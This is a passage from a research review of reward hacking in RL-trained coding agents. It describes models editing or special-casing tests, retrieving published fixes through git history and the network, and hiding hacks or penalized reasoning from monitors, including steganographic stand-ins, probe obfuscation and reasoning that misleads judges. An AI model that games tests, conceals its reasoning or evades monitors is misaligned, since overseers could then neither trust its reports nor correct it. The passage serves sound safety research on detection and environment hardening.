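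Developers still have reasons to penalize an agent's reasoning. It is often the clearest evidence of what the agent intended, and developers may also want presentable text because users read it or a regulator might. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes both motives. It also reports that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that penalizing a model's reasoning about a reward hack can remove the reasoning without stopping the hack.

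Keeping the detector away from the reasoning reduces this pressure but may not remove it. GRPO scores a whole attempt at once, so a penalty for changing a test also makes the model less likely to state that plan openly. According to the ratio above, this shouldn't favour silence, because open and silent hacks lose the same amount. But the formula treats each complete attempt separately, while a real model writes its reasoning, code and final message with the same parameters, so training on one can affect the others. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that penalizing disclosure in a model's final output can also lead the model to obscure its reasoning, and that this effect can carry over to unseen tasks.

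### Penalized words that disappeared from the reasoning

When a penalized topic vanishes from a model's reasoning, the remaining text might be filler. Or the model might be working out the answer internally as it writes, so that the particular words no longer matter. A third possibility is that the words still carry the penalized information in a form the detector misses, which Skaf and colleagues call steganographic reasoning. They investigated whether a penalty alone could produce it.

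The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for forbidden words in the reasoning. In the first two tasks, the penalty grew with the number of forbidden words but never exceeded 1. A plain text search detected the forbidden words. The team chose tasks on which the model did much better when it reasoned in writing.

In the first task, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct multiplied two numbers, and the team forbade the multiplication sign. The model found another way to write the operation. The team extended the list to seven terms, then to about 70, and each time the model switched to a term that wasn't on the list. This is Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy at the level of single words. The longer lists slowed training somewhat, with the three runs taking roughly 60, 80 and 110 minutes to converge.

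In the next task, the model had to follow a series of coin flips and give the side that ended up on top, without using the names of the two sides. It adopted arbitrary words as stand-ins, which differed between runs. To check that the model really used them, the team started its reasoning with text containing the stand-in for one side, always the same side regardless of the coin's true state. Over 320 questions, accuracy dropped from 98 percent to about 55 percent, close to guessing. Inserting the same text without a stand-in left accuracy at 98 percent. The stand-ins therefore carried information the model needed for its answer.

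Concealment wasn't easy to learn in this task. Only one of the three main runs found a working set of stand-ins within six hours. The team had also made it easier by letting the model learn the task before introducing the penalties and by encouraging varied output during training.

The third experiment tested whether the habit would extend to names that had never been penalized. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in short stories knew or believed, and the penalty applied to certain characters' names. The test stories contained other names, which the model had not seen in training. The model used names less in both the training and test stories, and stand-ins appeared in both almost as soon as the penalty began. So it had learned a general way of avoiding names, including ones that had never been penalized. Its answers got worse when names first almost disappeared,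 then recovered as stand-ins replaced them. Some names came back, and their use settled at an intermediate level.

None of these tasks involved cheating, which limits how far the results apply. The forbidden words were part of honest work. A coding agent under a penalty can stop editing tests, but this model couldn't stop keeping track of the coin without losing its reward. In the multiplication and coin tasks, the team also penalized very short responses, which blocked the simplest way to avoid the forbidden words. The experiments show that a model can learn to hide reasoning it needs and that hiding can generalize, but they don't show how often a model would hide a hack if it could give the hack up instead.

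The detector was also very weak, and a person reading the multiplication answers would probably have understood them at once. Skaf and colleagues chose it because it leaves no doubt about whether the model has escaped detection, and they say that more sophisticated monitors might produce different results. Their larger worry is that a model penalized for something trivial, such as swearing in its reasoning, might learn to conceal its reasoning and later hide dangerous plans. That goes well beyond unfamiliar names in short stories, and they didn't test it.

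### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run with real reward hacking, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

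During training, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Hacking had probably risen by about a quarter, but someone who followed only the wording would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. The 61 percent figure is the fall in vocabulary, not in openly mentioned hacks. If hacks became more common at the same rate as their signs, every 100 hacks at the start had become 126 by the end. By this estimate, hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80, or only about 10 percent. Most of the fall in vocabulary must then have had another cause. Perhaps the model said less about each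 hack, or wrote less about hacks it considered and rejected.

Google also did a similar run in which the developers had removed the reasoning from view, and the frequency of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes Google's evidence for concealment much stronger than a simple before-and-after count would be. In Wong and colleagues' monitored runs, the judge became less accurate as training continued, which also suggests concealment, but the cause was harder to isolate.

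The comparison supports only a claim about wording. The passage that Cheng quotes has no figure for how much hacking rose in the comparison run, and hacking often rises during reinforcement learning anyway. The penalty may not have changed the amount of hacking, or may even have slowed its growth. The reasoning remained somewhat useful, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. But a monitor that relied on those mentions would have missed three times the share of hacks it missed before.

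Google avoids training directly against its monitors, or using their output as a training signal, so that reasoning stays useful for monitoring, according to a passage of its safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Instead, it uses what the monitors find to repair training environments. A developer who follows this policy gives up a training signal from the detector that is often best at identifying intent.

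### Silence that nobody rewarded

Not every hack that an agent fails to mention is the result of a penalty. Hu and colleagues trained four open models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, on hard programming problems for 500 steps. They rewarded the models for passing the tests and for putting their reasoning in the required format, and did not penalize hacking or talk of hacking.

The test environment had three known weaknesses. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the models on invented documents about such environments, to imitate what a model might learn from ordinary technical documentation. A second, stricter grader without these weaknesses did not affect the reward. The team counted a solution as a hack only if its code contained one of the known exploits, passed the ordinary grader and failed the strict one.

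All four models learned to hack. The team had Claude Opus 4.8 read the reasoning accompanying each confirmed hack and decide whether the model had acknowledged the exploit, left it out or presented it as legitimate. In the two Qwen models, about 30 percent of hacks came with reasoning that omitted or disguised them. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the figure was nearly 100 percent, and omission was much more common than disguise.

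This could happen because, without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the more common of two equally rewarded actions tends to become even more common. A model that usually writes about the programming problem and then adds an exploit without comment could end up almost never mentioning the exploit, even though it got no extra reward for leaving it out. The hacks were also short, and a model can write a few memorized lines without planning them in words, whereas Skaf and colleagues' model couldn't follow a long series of coin flips without keeping notes.

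Disguise is harder to explain this way. In a related experiment, Hu and colleagues described the three exploits in the prompt, with instructions that ranged from requesting them to prohibiting them. Prohibition delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. Where the prompt opposed hacking, the models' reasoning often hid the exploit or made it look legitimate. When asked, one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, still classified the exploits as hacks, so it hadn't lost track of what counted as one, but it described its own use of them as preventing hacks. The prohibition carried no penalty, so something else caused even this more suspicious behaviour. Perhaps a model that has read a prohibition tends to continue with text that sounds compliant.

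Models also leave things out of their reasoning in other settings. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), describes tests from April 2025 in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. But reasoning that omits a hint isn't always misleading. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, whose work Exame also covers, showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness.

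If a developer finds that an agent under penalty hides 36 percent of its hacks, these results show that the figure means little without knowing how much the same agent would have hidden anyway. Google's accident is informative because Google had a starting rate of 11.2 percent and a comparison run. The results also weaken the usual advice drawn from the concealment view, which is never to penalize reasoning. Following that advice avoids one cause of uninformative reasoning, but Hu and colleagues' models show that the reasoning may be uninformative anyway.

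An agent's reasoning can even mislead a monitor. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 percent of them when it had only the record of actions, and 51 percent when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference or disclosed how many records the comparison covered. The monitor may have accepted plausible explanations for actions it would otherwise have questioned. If so, adding the reasoning would make a penalty based on such a monitor worse, because the penalty would favour agents that explain themselves well.

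### When training against a detector yields an honest model

The strongest reply to the concealment view comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI that set out to produce concealment. It used a coding environment in which models special-case the tests without being taught to. Earlier work on evading detectors had rewarded models directly for harmful output, so they had no honest way to earn the reward. In this environment, as on the `minutes` task, a model could earn it by writing a real solution.

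The detector was a probe that measured signs of deception in the model's internal activity as the model wrote, and the penalty depended on the probe's result. Training led to one of three outcomes. Some models stayed honest. Some kept deceiving, but their internal activity changed so that the probe no longer fired; the study's term for this is obfuscated activations. In others, the deceptive output changed into a form that the probe missed, which is termed obfuscated policy.

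The changes in internal activity occurred with or without the penalty, because a model's internal workings generally drift during reinforcement learning. Here again, something that looks like evasion had another cause. The penalty created an incentive only to change the output. *The Obfuscation Atlas* argues on theoretical grounds that this should be expected of policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, and a short calculation makes the point plausible.

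Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $d_\theta(y)$ for the probe's score on output $y$. The score depends on $\theta$ because the probe works on the model's own activity. The direction that would increase the average reward fastest is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-P\,d_\theta(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]\;-\;P\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta d_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first term makes high-scoring outputs more likely, while the second would change the model's internal activity so that the same output gets a lower probe score. Policy gradient methods compute only the first term because they treat the reward as a plain number attached to each output. The update therefore doesn't directly target the activity that the probe measures, although that activity can still shift as a side effect. If a developer instead let the training algorithm adjust the model through the probe, this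 would restore the second term and give the model a direct incentive to defeat the probe by changing its internal activity.

Training produced honest models when the penalty was high enough and drift was also penalized heavily enough. *The Obfuscation Atlas* concludes from this that probes of this kind can work as training signals for tasks prone to reward hacking. The concealment formula may explain why a developer would need both.

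In an invented example, the model can't solve the task honestly. At the start, it cheats openly in 5 percent of attempts, and the detector always catches this. In 0.1 percent, it cheats in a partly disguised way that the detector catches one time in five. In 0.001 percent, it cheats in a way the detector never catches. Any cheat passes the tests and earns 1, minus the penalty if the detector catches it. "Low charge" below means $\beta = 0.1$, and "high charge" means $\beta = 0.25$.

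| Share of attempts after training | Low charge, penalty 1 | Low charge, penalty 10 | High charge, penalty 1 | High charge, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheat | 1.2% | 0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Partly disguised cheat | 71.0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Fully hidden cheat | 5.2% | 18.8% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Honest failure | 22.6% | 81.2% | 92.7% | 99.9% |

With a low charge for drift and a small penalty, the partly disguised cheat takes over because it still earns 0.8 on average. A penalty of 10 lowers its average reward to -1 and eliminates it. But no penalty lowers the fully hidden cheat's reward, and its share more than triples once the behaviors competing with it are gone. Only the charge for drift limits it, because the model almost never tried it at the start. With a high charge and a small penalty, an open cheat earns the same as an honest failure, so training leaves it about as common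 as before.

The penalty for drift also limits legitimate learning. A correct solution that the model found once in 100,000 attempts would earn the same reward as the fully hidden cheat, and a high penalty would keep it just as rare. A developer who wants the model to learn repairs far beyond its starting ability has to let it drift far from its starting point, but then rare forms of concealment can also become more common. Training on tasks that the model can already solve fairly often would ease this conflict, but that isn't an option for many of the hardest software tasks.

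It is easier to make a model honest when hiding a cheat can't make it less likely to be caught. In *Countdown-Code*, the detector would catch a cheat however the model explained it, so the model had nothing to gain by hiding it, which may be part of why the penalties worked. The researchers acknowledge, though, that their environment covers only overt hacks in a single turn, not hacks spread over many steps, in which a model might hide its intent while continuing to cheat.

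Concealment can also make a model perform worse. In thezvi's reading of Google's results, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Skaf and colleagues saw a temporary drop of this kind, as their model's answers got worse before it had learned its stand-ins. A model that needs to think in writing to carry out a complicated hack would lose some performance by concealing it, at least until it learned in training how to avoid the loss. But loosening an assertion takes one line and no planning, so a model can leave it unmentioned without performing worse. For simple hacks like that, a developer gets more from a detector that checks the files, or from training the model to admit its hacks, than from penalizing what it writes while it works.

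## The view that the route should be closed or reframed, not penalized

Displacement and concealment both depend on a cheat still earning reward when nobody catches it. A developer can harden the training environment, which means changing it so that the cheat stops working, instead of trying to catch more cheats. Alternatively, the developer can leave the cheat available and change what the model learns from it, either by telling the model that it may take the shortcut or by training it to admit when it does.

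Most published work on hardening deals with agents that repair bugs in real repositories and look up the published fix.

### Why the fix is in the environment

Git, the program that records a project's changes, keeps the whole history in a hidden folder called `.git`. To set up a repair task, the developer restores the project's files to the last version before the repair (the base commit). The `.git` folder still contains the later history, so an agent can retrieve the published fix with a command or two.

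*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes how this happened with SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 repair tasks. The code that built the task environments removed later commits only from Python projects. For other languages, it cut the link to the online repository but left the local history intact. Agents could find the fix using the number of the original repair proposal, which they could get from the task description.

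The fix is usually online too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi on its own models, describes a task from the testing tool pytest in which the model installed a newer release and read its source code. On other tasks, the model downloaded a newer version of the file it had to repair, copied a project's current repository, or read the history of the original bug report. Each time, it stated the plan in its written reasoning.

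Telling agents not to look up the original code doesn't reliably stop them. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,174 runs, across 26 combinations of agent program and model, in which agents had to write a missing feature for a real repository. Agents were told not to retrieve the original code but could still access the repository's history and the network. They found and used the code in 16 percent of runs overall, and the figure reached 40 percent for one model.

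### Taking the answer away

Developers have found copies of the answer in at least five places.

| Where the answer is | How agents reach it | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Commits after the base commit | Git commands | Deleting those commits and their stored data |
| Older commits | Git commands | Deleting the whole history |
| Installed copies of the project | Reading the package folder | Deleting the copies |
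| Build output and caches | Reading or decompiling files | Cleaning up after the build |
| The internet | Download programs, package installers, web search | Cutting network access |

Deleting a Git branch or tag doesn't delete its commits. They stay in storage, and `git show` still displays them to anyone who has the right identifier. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) therefore purges the leftover data as well, checks that nothing later than the base commit remains, and cancels the run if anything does. A later review of 386 recorded runs still found five more leaks. In each, the agent had opened an older commit that changed one of the files in the official fix. The cleanup couldn't remove those commits without changing the task.

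Older commit history is a particular problem when an agent is asked to build something that the project once had. Wang and colleagues create tasks by removing a feature from a repository, so the answer is in the earlier commits. They first tried hiding only the commits that contained the reference code. Agents kept exploiting the remaining commits, because a feature usually develops over many commits by different people. The team now deletes the entire history and gives the agent a repository with a single commit.

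Closing one route also does little if another leads to the same answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair bluemonday, a library that strips malicious code from web pages. The agent searched the project's history and found a commit that made exactly the same change as the official fix. Web search could have led it to the same fix, so the researchers warn that disabling only history access or only web search is insufficient.

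Copies also turn up in unexpected places. Wang and colleagues' agents found the finished package among the libraries installed for the agent program itself. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, building a project with the official fix applied can leave traces of the fix. Xiaomi therefore deletes build logs, leftover patches and compiled files, and cleans caches even outside the repository.

Test edits are easier to deal with. Wang and colleagues grade each solution in a fresh environment and discard any changes the agent made to files that the tests use. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes training small repair agents in a set-up that withholds the program that runs the tests until the agent has finished. On the `minutes` task, a loosened assertion would then have no effect on the score. The developer doesn't have to decide whether the agent edited the test dishonestly, a judgment that makes penalties on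 test edits so error-prone.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a lighter method. It left the later commits in place, and kept the network open because agents need to install packages, but it blocked the commands `git log` and `git show`. An agent that tries either one is told that the command is not allowed and that it should use something else, and the rollout continues.

### What happens to the scores

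If agents have been looking up answers to pass, closing the route should lower their scores, at least at first. *Claw-SWE-Bench* compared eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing later commits. None scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.

*Arctic-SWE* reports a smaller, more detailed test. With the history intact and the network open, 39 of 60 trials (65 percent) passed. In 19 of those 39, the agent had used a loophole, most often by finding the fix in the history. With both routes closed, the pass rate was 50 percent and the researchers found no hacking.

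The overall score fell by 15 points, but honest performance apparently rose. The agent passed 33 percent of trials without a loophole in the open environment (20 of 60), and 50 percent in the closed one. It seems to have been looking up some repairs that it could have made itself. The Qwen Team's model showed the same pattern when a penalty took away its look-ups. Sixty trials is a small sample, though, so the difference between the two environments may be due to chance.

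Song and colleagues got a different result when they tested their agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, both with the two Git commands blocked and with them available.

| Model | Solved, commands blocked | Solved, commands available | Attempts with look-ups | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
| Then trained with reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

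The agent did slightly worse when it could cheat. Song and colleagues argue that it had never learned to cheat well, because the block was in force during both stages of training. Its look-ups succeeded no more often than its ordinary work.

That explanation can't account for the whole gap. After reinforcement learning, the 3-point difference amounts to 15 tasks, but only 28 attempts involved look-ups, and about 16 of those passed. Even if the agent would have solved all the other 12 honestly, 3 tasks would remain unexplained. Ordinary variation between runs or time spent on an unfamiliar tool could easily produce a difference of this size.

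The comparison also doesn't answer the main question, whether training with a block produces a better agent than training with a penalty or with neither, because it covers only one trained model, tested with the block on and off. It does suggest that an agent never rewarded for look-ups won't necessarily benefit from them when they become possible. Another explanation is that the model, built on the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wasn't capable enough to use them. In *Arctic-SWE*, a 9-billion-parameter model exploited the open environment much less than a 27-billion-parameter one.

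### Whether blocks have the same weakness as penalties

A list of blocked actions can fail in the same way as a list of penalized ones. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed a coding agent obtaining the original source code through Git history, the download programs `wget` and `curl`, the package installer `pip`, and Python's own networking functions. A developer who blocked only `curl` would leave the agent with three other ways to download the same code. Song and colleagues' block has a similar gap, since `git diff` can also display the contents of a later commit.

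He and colleagues avoided this by working at a lower level, hiding the `.git` folder and allowing network connections only to approved services. The network rule makes the answer unreachable through `wget`, `curl`, `pip`, Python's networking functions and any download program the developers have never heard of. A penalty has no real equivalent because it depends on recognizing the action.

So the weakness depends on what the list contains. A list of commands has the problem Yudkowsky describes, but a list of places where the answer is stored is much shorter, and a developer can hope to complete it. Even so, a developer can easily miss a place, such as the copy inside the agent program's own libraries.

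Developers can also look for leaks before training starts. Xiaomi built what it calls a hack agent solely to find ways of cheating in a training environment. The team gave it examples of earlier hacks, such as recovering a solution from a cache, and asked it to check for those and search for new ones. It found many routes that the team hadn't seen in training and that the existing cleanup had missed. The team closed these routes and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. They repeated this until the agent could no longer cheat successfully in any environment.

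This is an important advantage over a list of penalties that grows during training. The Qwen Team's reviewers could add a new shortcut to their list only after the model had used it repeatedly, and probably after the model had earned some reward from it. Xiaomi's hack agent finds shortcuts before the model in training can be rewarded for using them. But when the agent finds no more leaks, some may remain that it isn't capable of finding, and the model in training may eventually become better at cheating than the agent.

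In addition to the search, Xiaomi continued to audit rollouts during training, and a grading model set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of rollouts throughout. That rate is low, but each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, so a single step could have included nearly 500 confirmed hacks. The figure also omits any hacks that the auditors missed.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), IQuest Research's report on a coding model, describes a similar combination. The developers clean the environments before training and intercept commands during rollouts, using rules based on hacks they had observed. A blocked agent gets an explanation and can carry on. Afterwards, rule-based checks and a language-model judge review the rollouts. The developers drop confirmed hacks from training and use new cases to improve the rules. They also penalize reward hacking during reinforcement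 learning. The report gives no figure for how much each measure contributed, so it is better evidence of what developers consider necessary than of what works.

An audit of an agent's actions can reveal that it looked up the answer outside the repository, which cleaning the repository can't do.

### Cheats that no block can reach

Hardening works well against look-ups because the agent can do its job without the published fix. But special-casing happens in the source code, which the agent has to be able to edit, and no file permission or network rule can block a special case while allowing a real repair.

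Closing one route can therefore shift cheating to another, just as a penalty does. In the invented hard task from earlier, setting the reward for test edits to zero raised special-casing from 15 to 34 percent of attempts. A grader that restores the test files changes the reward in the same way.

Real training shows signs of this. Qwen's model kept seeking shortcuts in a hardened environment, most often by fitting its code to the visible tests. Xiaomi audited versions of its model that had trained on test results without another grader. As training pushed these versions to pass more tests, they increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors, relaxed input checks, or changed configuration settings specifically for the evaluation. Xiaomi doesn't call all of this reward hacking, and some of it is just bad programming. But such code raised the chance of passing the tests without making the software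 better, and no cleanup of the repository would have prevented it.

Xiaomi's remedy was a grader that compares all the attempts at a task and moves credit from the worse passing solutions to the better ones. Models trained this way tended to write smaller, more precise repairs. This remedy changes the reward, which suggests that hardening can only partly replace penalties.

### What hardening costs

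The most obvious drawback of closing routes is that they often have legitimate uses. Kim and colleagues instruct their judges that reading an older commit to find the source of a bug is ordinary debugging, even when the old code resembles the official repair. An agent that trains without any history can't learn to do this. Xiaomi and IQuest Research keep the history up to the base commit in their repair tasks, which lets agents learn the skill but leaves the kind of leak that survived the cleanup in *Code Isn't Memory*. Wang and colleagues don't keep this history, and for their tasks they have little alternative.

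Cutting off network access also causes problems. For one benchmark, *Arctic-SWE* kept the agent offline but opened a limited connection during grading so the tests could get the libraries they needed. Someone has to find and solve such problems for thousands of environments.

A less visible drawback is that a block may teach the agent nothing about the act it prevents. Suppose the agent tries `git log`, reads the refusal and then repairs the bug honestly. It gets the full reward, and training reinforces the forbidden command along with the repair. This is how the habit of replacing tests spread in Wong and colleagues' screening runs. The command does no harm while it is blocked, but users' own repositories may not block it.

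This doesn't seem to have happened, at least in Song and colleagues' case. With the commands available, 28 attempts included look-ups after reinforcement learning, down from 51 before. A blocked command wastes a step, which may be enough to make it less common. Xiaomi tried to change the habit directly. It took examples of its model's early hacks and had the model criticize its own reasoning, rewrite the faulty step and continue with the assigned task. The team then added these examples to an earlier stage of training and reports that they improved the model's behaviour, but doesn't say by how much.

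### Telling the model that it may take the shortcut

In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the environment as it is and states in the training prompt that the shortcut is acceptable. On the `minutes` task, the developer might write that the only aim is to make the tests pass and that editing them is fine. The developer removes this text after training.

A model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating on tests, sometimes starts to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). As a remedy, they proposed inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the hack. In their account, the harm comes less from the hack than from what it implies about the model. A model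 that edits tests against instructions is practising disobedience and deception, and training may strengthen those tendencies in general. If the instructions permit the edit, the model is obeying them, so there is less misbehaviour for it to generalize from.

A related explanation is that permission in the prompt leaves training with less to change, whatever the act means to the model. Suppose training raises the rate at which a model edits tests from 4 percent to 95 percent, which multiplies the odds of an edit by 456. If permission in the prompt had already brought the rate to 80 percent, training would need to multiply the odds by less than 5 to reach 95 percent. A smaller change to the model's parameters should have fewer side effects.

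*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides an independent replication. The researchers built a simple, open environment that induces reward hacking and ran reinforcement learning four or five times in each condition. Without any countermeasure, learning to hack made the model more misaligned on separate tests. Inoculation prompting, which reframes the hack, reduced this misalignment, and so did training in a robust version of the environment, which closes the route. These results don't show how a penalty would have compared.

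The same researchers also tried to inoculate the model without a prompt, by training it on invented documents intended to change its beliefs about reward hacking. When they questioned the model, it appeared to have accepted the new belief, but hacking still made it misaligned. The documents worked only when they taught the model a new association rather than replacing one it already had.

This failure is a problem for the explanation based on meaning. If permission helps by changing what the hack implies, a model that has come to see hacking differently should also be protected. The belief may have been too shallow to matter during training, as the title suggests, or the prompt may work for another reason.

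One possible explanation is that the model ties its bad behaviour to the prompt. Any distinctive text that appears throughout training and is missing from the tests could have this effect, whether or not it gives permission. Maxime Riché and a co-author who writes as nielsrolf argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) that this makes such experiments harder to interpret. A developer could check by training another copy of the model with an irrelevant but equally distinctive sentence. If that copy behaved just as well without the sentence, the effect didn't depend on permission.

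Behaviour that depends on a prompt can return. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, so that a model looks safe in ordinary tests. For an inoculated coding agent, an obvious trigger would be a request that resembles the training prompt, and users do write things like "just make the tests pass".

Inoculation also does nothing to stop the hack during training, and may well make it more common. If the model edits the tests in every attempt at the `minutes` task, every attempt earns the same reward and the model never learns to fix the function. Hardening helps the model learn this skill, because only real solutions then earn the reward.

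A model may keep using the hack after the permission is removed, even if it doesn't become misaligned in other ways. Wong and colleagues and *Countdown-Code* also tested inoculation, and the main objections to it are that the hack can persist and that results vary widely between runs. A developer who wants an agent that doesn't edit tests can't assume that inoculation will produce one. It makes more sense as protection against the side effects of hacks that other measures have failed to prevent.

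### Training the model to disclose

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) propose a different change. They train models to say in their written reasoning when they are exploiting a shortcut. They measure success by the rate of undisclosed hacking, which is the share of all responses in which the model exploits a shortcut without mentioning it.

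The rate of undisclosed hacks can fall a long way without any reduction in cheating. If a model hacks in half of its responses and mentions 80 percent of those hacks, the undisclosed rate is 10 percent. If it learns to mention 98 percent, the rate falls to 1 percent, though the model still hacks half the time. But a monitor can now find almost all of the hacks by reading what the model writes.

There is some reason to expect the habit of mentioning hacks to survive reinforcement learning. When two actions are rewarded equally, the more common one tends to become even more common. This may explain why Hu and colleagues' models didn't mention their hacks, and it should lead a model that starts out mentioning most of its hacks to keep doing so.

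A penalty based on the model's admissions would undo this, because a hidden hack would then receive more reward than a disclosed one. Disclosure therefore works better with hardening than with penalties. The developer can use the admissions to find and close leaks in the environment without giving the model a reason to stop reporting them.

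## Whether fewer detected hacks means fewer hacks

The number of hacks flagged by the detector used in training is the easiest measure to check, but it can't show whether an agent hacks less after a developer adds a penalty, because abstention, displacement and concealment all lower it.

### One count for three kinds of agent

In an invented example, an agent edits the tests in 40 of 100 rollouts, solves the task honestly in 30 and fails honestly in 30. The developer then penalizes test edits, and the number detected falls from 40 to 2. Three different responses by the agent could produce this drop. It could edit the tests in only 2 rollouts and stop cheating in the rest, solving 35 tasks honestly. It could edit the tests in 2 rollouts and write code that special-cases the test inputs in 38 others. Or it could still edit the tests in 40 rollouts but disguise 38 of the edits.

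Suppose the developer also has a second detector that wasn't used in training, looks for both kinds of cheating and catches about four in five cheats. The developer also has hidden tests that don't affect the reward. Every cheating solution fails them, as do three honest ones that miss an edge case.

| Rollouts out of 100 | Training detector | Second detector: test edits | Second detector: special cases | Pass visible tests, fail hidden ones | Pass visible tests |
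|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 40 | 32 | 0 | 43 | 70 |
| Abstention | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 37 |
| Displacement | 2 | 2 | 30 | 43 | 70 |
| Concealment | 2 | 32 | 0 | 43 | 70 |

The hidden tests identify the abstaining agent, but only the second detector can distinguish displacement from concealment, because it records which cheat it found. The pass rate on the visible tests is an easily checked hint, since it drops only for the abstaining agent. But it would also hold steady if that agent learned to solve the tasks, as the developer hopes. The falling hack rate reported by the Qwen Team was measured with the same detector used for the penalty, so it belongs in the first column.

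A little algebra shows why better bookkeeping with the same detector doesn't help. Let $h$ be the share of rollouts that contain a hack, $d$ the chance that the detector catches a hack and $f$ the chance that it flags an honest rollout. The share it flags is

$$q = dh + f(1-h).$$

If a detector flags 90 percent of hacks ($d = 0.9$) and 2 percent of other rollouts ($f = 0.02$), then a fall in the true hacking rate $h$ from 40 to 10 percent of rollouts lowers the flagged share from 37.2 to 10.8 percent. If $h$ stays at 40 percent while $d$ falls to 0.24, the flagged share also falls to 10.8 percent. A developer can calculate $h$ from the flagged share only by measuring $d$ again after training, on rollouts whose true status is known from another source. In *hacktrace*, for example, hidden tests and a judge label the rollouts, and the detector has access to neither.

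The judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training also became less accurate, so a second detector isn't safe merely because nobody trained against it. All their judges had performed about equally well on a fixed set of examples beforehand, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once training began. The team could measure these losses only because it had the real tests.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

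*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) identifies hacks without a detector. It uses 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, with tests that a language model altered to contradict the written description. There are two versions of the altered tests. On the `minutes` task, one would require -91 where the description implies -90, and the other would require both answers for the same input. Agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong. An agent can therefore pass only by taking a shortcut, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

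GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the repair tasks with one altered value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On contest problems with one altered value, it passed 2.9 percent. The agents used four routes:

- They edited the tests.
- They special-cased the tested inputs.
- They redefined comparison. GPT-5 once returned an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory assertions both held.
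- They stored extra information between calls. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted how often the test had called a function and returned a different value the second time.

On the contradictory repair tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79 percent of their hacks. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four routes in more than 14 percent of their hacks.

The team then made the tests read-only by undoing any edits before scoring. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing tests. The other three ways of cheating were still possible, because agents carry them out in the source code they have to write. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

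The models weren't trained between these conditions, so the remaining hacks weren't a learned response to the restriction. But they indicate which hacks a penalty on test edits would leave in place. If training mostly strengthens what a model already does, a model like GPT-5, which regularly used four routes, has more alternatives to editing tests than a model that nearly always edits them.

Because every pass on these tasks is a known hack, they also measure $d$ directly. Judges built on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86 to 89 percent of the hacks on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on repair tasks. Some of the missed hacks came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions. On real repositories, a judge may therefore miss half the hacks even before training pressures the agent to hide them.

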